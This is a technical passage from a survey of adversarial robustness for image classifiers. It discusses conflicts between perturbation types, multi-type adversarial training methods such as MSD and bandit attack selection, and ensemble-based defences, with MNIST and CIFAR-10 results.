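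The feature $x_0$ strongly predicts the label by itself. Each of the other $d$ features predicts it weakly and is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the label. The constant α sets how informative these $d$ features are together.

With $d = 400$ and $\alpha = 2$, the mean of each weak feature is 0.1 or −0.1. One of them alone gives the right label only about 54% of the time. Their sum averages 40 or −40 with a standard deviation of 20, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. If $p_0$ is 0.95, two simple classifiers have these accuracies:

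| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.2 | ℓ1 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_0$ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the other 400 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.1% |

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift all 400 weak features by 0.2, moving their sum by 80, but cannot change the sign of $x_0$. The ℓ1 attacker can reverse that sign but can move the sum by only 2. Whether a feature is robust, as Ilyas and colleagues define the term, therefore depends on the perturbation type as well as the feature.

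A cleverer classifier might be expected to use both kinds of clue and resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that none can. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2η and an ℓ1 budget of 2, every classifier $f$ satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_\infty(f) + R_1(f)\big) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $R_\infty$ and $R_1$ are its error rates under the two attacks. In other words, its two robust accuracies add up to at most 100%. A classifier that ignores the input and always answers +1 already gets 50% under each. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair of types mutually exclusive perturbations.

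The proof needs only one perturbation of each type. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts $2y\eta$ from every weak feature, so that the weak features look like those of the opposite label. The ℓ1 attacker replaces $x_0$ with $-x_0$. After the ℓ∞ perturbation, an example labelled +1 has $x_0$ pointing to +1 and weak features pointing to −1. An example labelled −1 has exactly the same distribution after the ℓ1 perturbation, so any prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other.

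To turn this into numbers, let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when $x_0$ points to +1 and the weak features to −1, and let $b$ be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Then

$$\text{accuracy under the ℓ∞ change} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b), \qquad \text{accuracy under the ℓ1 change} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + b - a),$$

and the two add up to exactly 1. The classifier that uses only $x_0$ has $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$, which gives 95% and 5%. An attacker who picks the best change for each example can only lower these figures, as in the table, where the 5% becomes 0% because the attacker leaves alone the examples that are already wrong.

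The result extends to any pair of measures ℓp and ℓq with $1/p + 1/q = 1$ and $p$ below 2. It doesn't cover ℓ2, whose partner under this formula is ℓ2 itself.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid, let $x_0$ vary around $y$, and treat a rotation or shift as moving $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions. A classifier can resist these moves by ignoring all $N$ positions, but it must then rely on the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse. The full version of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* gives an estimate for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, which give 49 positions, with at least 200 weak features and α at 2. One classifier has less than 10% error against ℓ∞ changes and another has less than 10% against shifts, but any single classifier averages at least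 about 42.5% error over both types.

These theorems do not show that the types exclude each other on real images, because they assume a distribution that Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge is much simpler than real data. The exclusion also depends on the budgets. If the ℓ∞ budget drops from 2η to 1.5η, the attacker can no longer fully reverse the weak features. The full version of their paper gives a non-linear classifier that then keeps at least 65% accuracy against either type, even with the ℓ1 budget raised to 3. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how strongly the types conflict on digits.

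### Three ways to combine the types

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training rules. Both attack each training image $x$ once with every perturbation type, which gives the altered images $A_1(x), \dots, A_n(x)$. The average rule trains on all of them, and the worst-type rule trains only on the one with the highest loss:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, A_i(x), y), \qquad L_{\text{max}} = \max_{i}\; L(\theta, A_i(x), y).$$

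Suppose a training image has a loss of 0.4 under the ℓ∞ attack, 2.0 under ℓ1 and 0.9 under ℓ2, and two weight updates are possible.

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| After update A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| After update B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The average rule favours update A, which improves two losses that were already low and leaves the ℓ1 loss unchanged. The worst-type rule favours update B and fits union accuracy better, because one successful attack makes an image count as a failure. Ibrahim and colleagues' variance penalty is a compromise between the two rules, and with β at 1 it would also favour B.

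Under both rules, each attack runs separately and uses only its own kind of step. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, introduced multi steepest descent (MSD), a single attack that can switch between types at every step. It starts with no change, δ = 0, and repeats the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
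2. Make one trial step for each type. The ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the same amount along the sign of its gradient. The ℓ2 step moves along the gradient itself. The ℓ1 step changes only a few pixels, those with the largest gradients.
3. Project each trial change back into the budget for its own type.
4. Keep the trial change that gives the highest loss.

In symbols, with $v_p$ for the step and $P_p$ for the projection that belong to type $p$, each round computes

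$$\delta_p = P_p\big(\delta + v_p(\delta)\big) \text{ for every type } p, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \arg\max_{\delta_p} L(\theta, x + \delta_p, y).$$

If the loss is 0.5 and the trial steps raise it to 0.7 for ℓ∞, 0.6 for ℓ2 and 0.9 for ℓ1, MSD keeps the ℓ1 step. In the next round it may take an ℓ∞ step from there, which a separate ℓ∞ attack could not do because it would never have reached that point. The last projection keeps the final perturbation within the budget of at least one type.

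MSD also needs fewer gradients. In Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST training, the ℓ∞ attack takes 40 steps and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks take 100 each, for a total of 240 gradient computations per image. Maini and colleagues' MSD attack takes 100 steps, and each step computes one gradient and evaluates the loss once for each perturbation type.

All three rules depend on a good ℓ1 attack, and plain PGD is a poor one because the steepest ℓ1 step changes only one pixel at a time, which makes progress slow. Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed SLIDE, which moves every pixel whose gradient is above a chosen percentile and skips pixels already at 0 or 1 that cannot move further. On CIFAR-10, training with a fixed percentile made the network overfit to that version of the attack. They solved this by drawing the percentile at random, between 80% and 99.5%, for each attack. Maini and colleagues similarly change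 a random number of pixels, from 5 to 20, at each step. Variety within a single perturbation type can therefore be necessary too.

### ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 together on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh trained Mądry and colleagues' MNIST architecture for ten epochs under each rule, using a third of the perturbation budget in the first epoch to speed up convergence. They tested each network on 1,000 digits with several attacks per perturbation type, including gradient-free ones. They ran PGD and SLIDE with 100 steps and 40 restarts.

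| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ1, 10 | ℓ2, 2 | Union | Average of the three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% | 38.2% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 43.0% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| All three, average rule | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% | 63.0% |
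| All three, worst-type rule | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 63.4% |

Training on ℓ∞ perturbations alone gave 91.1% accuracy against them but barely affected accuracy against ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. Accuracy against the union of all three types was only 6.8%. Training on ℓ1 perturbations helped against ℓ2 perturbations, and vice versa, but both gave almost no protection against ℓ∞ perturbations. Training on all three types raised union accuracy to about 50%, with clean accuracy near 97%.

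If the perturbation types did not conflict, a single network could match the best specialist on each type. Its union accuracy could be as high as 71.8%, the lowest of the three specialist scores. The network trained with the worst-type rule scored 19 points lower.

Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, because the networks' thresholds hide useful gradients from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training. The thresholds also create conflict directly. They block most ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 10 can raise 33 black pixels just past a threshold of 0.3, and one with an ℓ2 budget of 2 can raise 44.

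The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where few pixels are close to black or white. Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The worst-type rule reached 61.1% on the union, compared with a possible 66.2%. The comparison with MNIST is loose because this experiment used only two perturbation types and smaller budgets relative to what the images can tolerate. Still, it suggests that much of the MNIST gap is specific to MNIST.

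### Rotations, shifts and blended attacks

ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts conflicted much less on MNIST than the theorem might suggest. Here the attacker could turn a digit by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. During training, the attack tried ten random combinations per image and kept the worst. In testing, it tried every combination on a grid.

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | Rotation and shift | Union |
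|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rotation and shift | 99.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Both, average rule | 99.2% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 82.9% |
| Both, worst-type rule | 98.9% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |

Each specialist fails almost completely against the other's attack, but one network trained on both types kept 83.8% union accuracy, not far below the possible 91.4%, and lost little clean accuracy. The specialists' failures therefore came mostly from training on only one type rather than from a limit on what one network can learn.

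Under the worst-type rule, most of the images that the network still misclassified were misclassified under both attacks. The network failed on 10.4% of images under ℓ∞ changes, 14.4% under rotations and shifts, and 16.2% under at least one of the two. It therefore failed on 8.6% under both, compared with about 1.5% if the failures had been independent.

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who uses one perturbation type per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested a blended attack, which divides the allowed perturbation between two types. For a share β between 0 and 1, the attacker applies a random rotation and shift within β times the usual limits, then an ℓ∞ perturbation of at most (1 − β) × 0.3. With β at 0.5, the attacker can rotate the digit by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and change each pixel by up to 0.15. The attacker tries several blends and keeps the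 one that is worst for the classifier.

Blending lowered the worst-type network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of blend lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, while blending ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh did not test the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 blend on MNIST, because gradient masking would have made the result unreliable.

A linear classifier shows why blending ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes gains so little. In the earlier example with 784 weights of size 0.05, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 moves the score by 3.92 and an ℓ1 budget of 10 moves it by 0.5. Using half of each budget moves it by 1.96 + 0.25 = 2.21, less than the ℓ∞ attack alone. Any other blend also moves the score by a weighted average of 3.92 and 0.5, so it can't exceed 3.92. This argument fails for rotations, because a rotation moves the digit's strokes to pixels with different weights. Tramèr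 and Boneh proved that, on their artificial task, blending an ℓ∞ change with a rotation or shift is strictly stronger than either change alone against a broad class of linear classifiers.

An attacker can gain from blending even ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes if the classifier is not linear. On the artificial task, the non-linear classifier kept at least 65% accuracy against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η or an ℓ1 budget of 3. A blended attacker can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to bring the mean of every weak feature to zero, and a third of the ℓ1 budget to set $x_0$ to zero. The altered example then contains no information about its label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

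### Multi steepest descent on MNIST

Maini and colleagues used the same MNIST architecture and test budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, but more attack methods. They ran most of their attacks from ten random starts on the first 1,000 test images.

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ1, 10 | ℓ2, 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 90.3% | 4.2% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| ℓ1 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
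| ℓ2 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 43.4% | 69.2% | 0.4% |
| All three, average rule | 99.1% | 65.2% | 39.2% | 60.1% | 34.9% |
| All three, worst-type rule | 98.6% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 61.9% | 42.1% |
| All three, MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 65.0% | 67.9% | 58.4% |

MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy, compared with 42.1% for the worst-type rule and 34.9% for the average rule. It was close to the specialists against ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes but almost 28 points behind the ℓ∞ specialist. MSD also beat the two networks that Schott and colleagues designed for this problem, which classify an image by how well a separate model of each digit class can reproduce it. Maini and colleagues report that union accuracy was at most 39% for one of these networks and 8% for the other, although Schott and colleagues tested them with slightly different budgets.

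The average and worst-type rules were also hard to tune. Maini and colleagues tried each rule with 24 combinations of step sizes. The worst-type rule exceeded 40% union accuracy in only about a tenth of its runs, and the average rule was even more sensitive to step size. MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of its runs. Nearly all the networks scored above 50% against gradient-based attacks alone, so the low scores came mainly from the one gradient-free attack in that test.

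Both simpler rules needed manual corrections to reach the scores in the table. Maini and colleagues used an ℓ1 training budget of 12 instead of 10 for both, to give ℓ1 changes more influence. They also stopped the worst-type run after four epochs, because further training biased the network towards ℓ∞ robustness. With MSD, they could correct such a bias by adjusting the relative step sizes, but this did not help with the simpler rules.

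On CIFAR-10 the two simpler rules switched order, with the average rule reaching 40.6% accuracy on the union and the worst-type rule 34.9%. MSD again did best, with 47.0%. The worst-type rule therefore does not always give better union accuracy in practice, although in theory it should.

### Why the two worst-type scores differ

Tramèr and Boneh's worst-type network scored 52.4% on the union, and Maini and colleagues' version scored 42.1%. Maini and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their stronger test. When they retested their MSD network using attacks like Tramèr and Boneh's and no restarts, its union accuracy rose from 58.4% to 65.2%. Changing the test can therefore make a difference of about 7 points, most of the 10-point gap.

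This explanation assumes that Tramèr and Boneh did not restart their attacks, but their published paper reports 40 restarts for PGD and SLIDE. Their test was probably stronger than Maini and colleagues' imitation of it, so training may explain more of the gap. The two worst-type networks differed most under ℓ∞ changes, where Tramèr and Boneh's scored 71.7% and Maini and colleagues' scored 51.0%. Tramèr and Boneh's first epoch with a reduced budget may have helped balance the types, as Maini and colleagues suggest. Maini and colleagues may also have undertrained their network by stopping after four epochs.

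The size of MSD's advantage is therefore uncertain. It is 16 points over the worst-type network that Maini and colleagues trained, but only 6 over Tramèr and Boneh's. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points because it comes from 1,000 images. A fair comparison would run the same attacks on both groups' networks.

### Newer results on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh suggested avoiding gradient masking by training on gradient-free attacks or by extending provable defences to several perturbation types. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) took the second approach in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. Their method trains on an upper bound on the loss over a small region around an adversarial example. It combines the bounds for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations by taking a weighted sum, using the larger of the two, or randomly assigning half of each batch to each type. They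 measure the share of images for which they can prove that no change within any of the budgets alters the label.

Jiang and colleagues found the same conflict between perturbation types. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness had 6.0% provable accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations, and one trained for ℓ2 had 0% against ℓ∞. Gradient masking cannot explain these figures, since the proofs do not rely on an attack. However, a failed proof doesn't mean an adversarial example exists, so the true accuracies may be higher.

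To reduce the conflict, Jiang and colleagues add a term to the loss that encourages the network to be robust to both types on the same images. This raises union accuracy even if accuracy against each type stays the same, because fewer images fail under only one of them. For MNIST, the abstract reports an improvement "to 32.0%", while the list of contributions says "up to 32.0%", so it is unclear whether 32.0% is the final accuracy or the gain. Either way, it can't be compared with MSD's 58.4%, which is an upper limit measured with attacks, not a guarantee.

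*Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks* (2022) instead tries to separate an altered image into the original digit and the attacker's change, and to identify the type of change. On MNIST, its method was about 15% more accurate on average than adversarially trained networks under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. However, those attacks were all versions of PGD, and in Maini and colleagues' tests a gradient-free attack exposed most of the weak networks.

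Recent work on union accuracy mostly uses colour photographs. *S2O* (2026), for example, reports a new best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. It adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-type method. MSD's 2019 result of 58.4% is therefore still a useful reference point for MNIST.

### Choosing among 21 attacks

The average and worst-type rules run every attack on every image, so they require more computation as the number of perturbation types grows. Stochastic adversarial training requires less. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) describes it as picking one attack at random for each input. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, also use one attack at a time but choose it based on how much it has helped so far.

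The experiments used 21 attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, 17 visible distortions such as fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression, and one attack based on a model of human perception. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), not MNIST. The networks had already been trained against one ℓp type and were then trained for ten more epochs.

Wang and colleagues first measured how 11 of the attacks affect one another on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on one attack for three epochs, then on the next, and recorded how accuracy under every attack changed at each stage. Training on ℓ∞ changes raised accuracy under ℓ2 changes by 7.7 points, but training on ℓ2 changes lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ changes by 10.5 points. Training on ℓp attacks also helped against most distortions, even though training on most distortions reduced ℓp robustness. The total loss in accuracy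 was larger than the total gain.

The order of training may account for some of this asymmetry. The network was already robust to ℓ∞ changes at the start, so it could lose that robustness when training moved to another attack. Training from the same starting network for every attack would separate the effect of the attack from that of its position in the sequence.

The method, called Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler with several slot machines, who must divide the plays between the machine that has paid best and those whose payouts are still uncertain. At each training step, the method does the following:

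1. Give every attack $v$ a reward $R_v$, which is the sum of its effect on its own loss and its estimated effect on the losses of the other attacks.
2. Turn the reward into a score that also favours attacks used less often.
3. Draw one attack at random, with a probability proportional to its score times a weight $w_v$ for its importance.
4. Train on images altered by that attack, with a weight of 8/9 on the adversarial loss and 1/9 on the clean loss.

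An attack's effect on its own loss is the rate at which the logarithm of that loss has fallen over its most recent uses. The effect on other attacks is harder to estimate, because only one attack runs at a time. For every other attack $k$, the method compares the loss $L_k$ at the last two steps that used it, and divides the change among the attacks used in between:

$$R_v^{\text{tradeoff}} = \sum_{k \neq v} w_k \cdot \frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}} \cdot \log\frac{L_k^{\text{previous}}}{L_k^{\text{current}}},$$

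where $n_{v,k}$ is the number of those steps that used attack $v$. Suppose the loss under blur falls from 1.5 to 1.2 over an interval of ten steps, four of which used ℓ2 changes. The logarithm is 0.22, so with a weight of 1 the ℓ2 attack receives 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.09. Every other attack used in the interval also receives positive credit, including any that made blur robustness worse. The method can identify a harmful attack only over many intervals with different mixtures.

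The score combines this reward with a bonus for attacks that the method has rarely tried:

$$\text{score}_v = \exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}},$$

where $N_v$ counts the uses of attack $v$, $N$ counts the uses of all attacks, and α is a setting, here 10. After 1,000 steps the bonus is 0.83 for an attack used 20 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times. Without the bonus, an attack with a poor early reward might rarely get another chance.

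The table compares the bandit rule with other ways of training on the same 21 attacks. PCGrad computes the gradient for every attack and adjusts those that conflict before combining them. Accuracies are weighted averages over the attacks, and times are averages over the three datasets.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.5% | 16.6% | 40.2% | None |
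| One attack at random | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 2,387 s |
| Average rule | 51.5% | 27.4% | 56.3% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad | 52.1% | 28.1% | 57.6% | 47,824 s |
| Bandit rule | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% | 2,408 s |

The bandit rule came within 0.3 points of PCGrad or beat it, and took about 40 minutes instead of 13 hours. It also had the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets. Nearly all the time saved comes from running one attack per step, which random choice also does. Compared with random choice, the bandit rule gained 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, about the size of the variation between repeated runs. The gain was clearly larger only on SVHN, at 1.9 points. When Wang and colleagues removed the credit for effects on other attacks, accuracy on SVHN fell to 55.8%, the same as random choice, so the gain there seems to come from accounting for conflicts between types.

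Adding more perturbation types did not remove the conflict. As Wang and colleagues added more groups of distortions to training on CIFAR-10, average accuracy over all attacks rose steadily, but accuracy under ℓp perturbations fell slightly. In the final CIFAR-10 comparison, the bandit rule averaged 52.9% accuracy over the three ℓp types, compared with 53.8% for random choice, but its higher accuracy on the other attacks offset this loss.

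These averages are also a poor guide to union accuracy, which Wang and colleagues do not report. On CIFAR-10, each ℓp attack has a weight of 6 and each of the other 18 attacks has a weight of 1, or 1/36 of the total. If accuracy under fog fell from 50% to zero, union accuracy would be zero, but the average would drop by only 1.4 points.

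## Using several source models and varied ensembles

A developer can also generate the adversarial training examples from several source models, or replace the single classifier with several that vote. Both measures help mainly against transfer attacks, and much less against an attacker who has the weights.

### How a network weakens its own attack

FGSM training lowers the loss at the one point in the ℓ∞ box that FGSM reaches. The network can achieve this by labelling the whole box correctly, or by bending the loss near the image so that the gradient leads to a harmless point. Suppose darkening a pixel by 0.3 raises the loss to 5, while brightening it by 0.3 leaves the loss at 0.1. If training adds a small ripple, so that the loss at first rises as the pixel brightens, FGSM brightens the pixel and finds a loss of only 0.1. The damaging change still works, but FGSM no longer finds it. Tramèr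 and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum, in which

$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}},\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

One experiment on MNIST compared FGSM with a strong iterative attack by dividing the loss FGSM reached by the loss the iterative attack reached. For a small convolutional network, this ratio was 17% after ordinary training and 0% after FGSM training. For a fully connected network that stayed close to linear, it fell from 49% to 16%. FGSM may have kept more of its strength against the second network because a linear network has no ripples in its loss.

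Two checks that need little computation reveal the problem. One takes a small random step before computing the gradient, to get away from the ripple. The other uses FGSM examples made with a different network. An FGSM-trained MNIST network with tanh units mislabelled 3.7% of images under ordinary FGSM, but 17.1% with the random step first and 29.3% of the examples from another network, so the ordinary FGSM result understates how vulnerable the network is.

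Adversarial training also makes a network's single-step examples less effective against other networks. On ImageNet, single-step examples from an ordinary Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on an undefended Inception v4, while those from an adversarially trained Inception v3 caused 31.1%. This drop would not necessarily occur if the trained network had only learned to resist strong examples.

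Adding the random step to training did not make an MNIST network robust to PGD in this experiment. The network kept over 90% accuracy under the attack used in training but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. Wong and colleagues' version, with a different random start and a longer step, nearly matched PGD training, so these details matter a good deal.

### Examples from fixed models

Ensemble adversarial training produces a single classifier, despite its name. The developer first trains one or more other models and freezes them. For each batch, the adversarial examples come from either the current network or one of the frozen models, chosen at random. Changes in the network's loss surface can weaken the examples generated from it, but not those from the frozen models, so the network has to learn to classify those. Kwon and Lee also used a separate local model, but only one, and they added no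 examples generated from the network being trained.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with four network designs, using FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and 12 epochs of training. They trained each design in three ways: on its own adversarial examples alone, with added examples from one frozen model of the same design, and with added examples from three frozen models of different designs. They then tested the results against fresh source models of all four designs, running FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD with a Carlini-Wagner loss on each, for 12 transfer attacks in total. The sets of three frozen models each left out one of the four designs used in the test.

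Each cell gives accuracy under the most damaging of the 12 attacks, then the average over all 12.

| Network | Own examples only | One frozen model added | Three frozen models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 89.2% / 92.3% | 93.4% / 94.8% | 93.5% / 95.7% |
| Three convolutional layers, random masking of input pixels | 91.1% / 94.5% | 93.2% / 94.7% | 91.2% / 94.9% |
| Two convolutional layers with tanh units | 70.7% / 81.3% | 82.8% / 89.3% | 85.5% / 91.6% |
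| Four fully connected layers | 67.5% / 76.5% | 61.4% / 72.0% | 70.2% / 84.4% |

Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. For the first and third networks, most of the gain under the worst attack came from a single frozen model, even though it had the same design as the network being trained and so added little variety. The fully connected network, however, did worse with one frozen model and better with three. The network with masked inputs gained least, probably because masking already varied its training examples. Tramèr and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

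Their ImageNet results show the two effects more clearly. Adding two frozen models to the training of an Inception v3 network lowered its error under the worst transfer attack from 40.8% to 34.0%. Adding a third lowered it only to 33.4%, while error under a white-box single-step attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. They conclude that the main benefit comes from generating examples independently of the network being trained, and that variety among the source models adds only a little.

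A theoretical bound indicates when variety should help. For a training attack distribution $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$, a future one $\mathcal{A}^*$ and $N$ training examples, it has the form

$$|\hat{R}(h, \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) - R(h, \mathcal{A}^*)| \;\leq\; \text{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + \text{terms that shrink as } N \text{ grows},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the classifier's average loss in training and $R$ is its expected loss under the future attack. The term disc is small if a classifier that does well against the training attacks also tends to do well against the future one. More varied sources can make that likelier for transfer attacks. A white-box attacker computes examples on the finished network, and these may differ so much from the training examples that the bound guarantees nothing useful.

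On ImageNet, white-box iterative attacks and attacks that take a random step before a single gradient step did about as much damage to the ensemble-trained networks as to the network trained on its own adversarial examples. The random-step attack had caused 64.8% error on that network. On MNIST, the only white-box test of the ensemble-trained networks used plain FGSM, the attack that single-step training is most likely to weaken, so their accuracy under white-box PGD is unknown.

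### Penalising aligned gradients

Instead of hardening one classifier, a developer can train several and average their outputs, in the hope that an attack on one member will not fool the rest. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, reasoned that a change raises the loss of two members together when their gradients point the same way. They therefore added a penalty on the cosine similarity between the members' gradients:

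$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_a,\, \nabla_x L_b)\big), \qquad \text{total loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i + \lambda \cdot \text{GAL}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss of member $i$, $N$ is the number of members and λ is 0.5. The exponential gives extra weight to the most similar pair. For three members with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 1.49. It falls to 1.43 if all three similarities equal their average of about 0.33, and to 1.10 if the three gradients are at right angles to each other.

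They trained ensembles of five small convolutional networks on MNIST and attacked them with examples from another five-network ensemble of the same design. They also combined the penalty with ensemble adversarial training, using one frozen source model. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging of five transfer attacks.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 85.7% | 0.7% |
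| Gradient penalty | 99.2% | 96.9% | 16.9% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 99.4% | 98.8% | 42.5% |
| Both | 99.3% | 98.2% | 61.4% |

The penalty alone helped, but adversarial examples from a frozen model helped far more at the larger perturbation budget. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from noise, because Kariyappa and Qureshi describe adding noisy copies of the images only for the penalised ensembles. They ran no white-box attacks.

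In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later ran stronger attacks on CIFAR-10. Kariyappa and Qureshi had reported at least 50.0% accuracy for five ResNet-20 networks, a standard small design, under transfer attacks at a budget of 0.03. Yang and colleagues trained a similar ensemble, made 30 attacked versions of each image, and counted the defence as failing on an image if any version succeeded. Accuracy was 33.3%, and it dropped to 9.2% when the source ensembles were trained with the same gradient penalty and to 0.5% under white-box PGD.

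### Penalising similar wrong-class scores

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, penalised similarity in the members' outputs instead of their gradients. Every member should still give the correct label the highest probability, but the members should disagree about which wrong labels come next. For each member, they drop the correct label's probability and scale the remaining probabilities to an ℓ2 length of 1. These lists form the columns of a matrix $M$, and the diversity is

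$$\text{ED} = \det(M^\top M).$$

For two members, ED equals 1 minus the square of the cosine similarity between their lists of probabilities for the wrong digits. Suppose both give an image of a 3 a probability of 0.86 for "3". If the first gives 0.06 to "7" and 0.08 to "9", and the second swaps these two values, their similarity is 0.96 and ED is 0.08. If the second instead gives all of its remaining 0.14 to "8", ED is 1.

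The training loss is the sum of the members' cross-entropy losses minus

$$\alpha \cdot H(\text{average prediction}) + \beta \cdot \log(\text{ED}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is larger when the average prediction is less certain. The entropy term is necessary because cross-entropy alone drives all the wrong-label probabilities towards zero, leaving nothing to diversify. With three members, ten classes and the settings in the MNIST experiment (α = 2, β = 0.5), the ideal solution gives the correct digit a probability of about 0.59. Each member then divides the rest among three wrong labels that the other two members leave at zero.

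Pang and colleagues tested three ResNet-20 networks on MNIST under white-box attacks.

| White-box attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Entropy and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 21.5% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| I-FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 12.2% | 69.5% | 73.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 50.7% | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.15 | 6.3% | 36.2% | 41.0% |

Clean error also fell slightly, from 0.32% to 0.28%. Most of the improvement under attack came from the entropy term, although this term also made the ensemble members more diverse. The iterative attacks were weak because their ten steps of ε/10 were too short in total for PGD to cross the perturbation box from a random start, and their largest budget was half the usual 0.3 for MNIST.

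Longer attacks removed most of the robustness on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.01, Pang and colleagues measured 48.4% accuracy under PGD for a three-member ensemble. Yang and colleagues used 50 steps of ε/5 from five random starts and measured 9.3% for the same kind of ensemble. At 0.02, the figures were 30.4% and 0.4%. With eight members at 0.02, accuracy was 4.9% under white-box attack but only 0.4% under transfer attack, whereas white-box attacks should lower accuracy more if the defence has useful gradients.

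*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) also re-examined this defence, using attacks designed for it. Yang and colleagues cite that work for the conclusion that such ensembles remain "highly non-robust". The defence constrains which wrong labels the members prefer on unaltered images, but it does not prevent a single change to an image from raising the score of the same wrong label in all of them.

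### Why low transfer does not protect the whole ensemble

An attacker who has every member's weights can target the average output directly, so an attack on one member doesn't need to transfer to the others. A budget of about 0.051 defeats the linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.05 and a margin of 2. Suppose a second member has the same margin and weight size, but its weights match the first member's in sign on only half of the pixels. The two gradients are then at right angles, so an attack computed on one member doesn't change the other's score, however large the budget.

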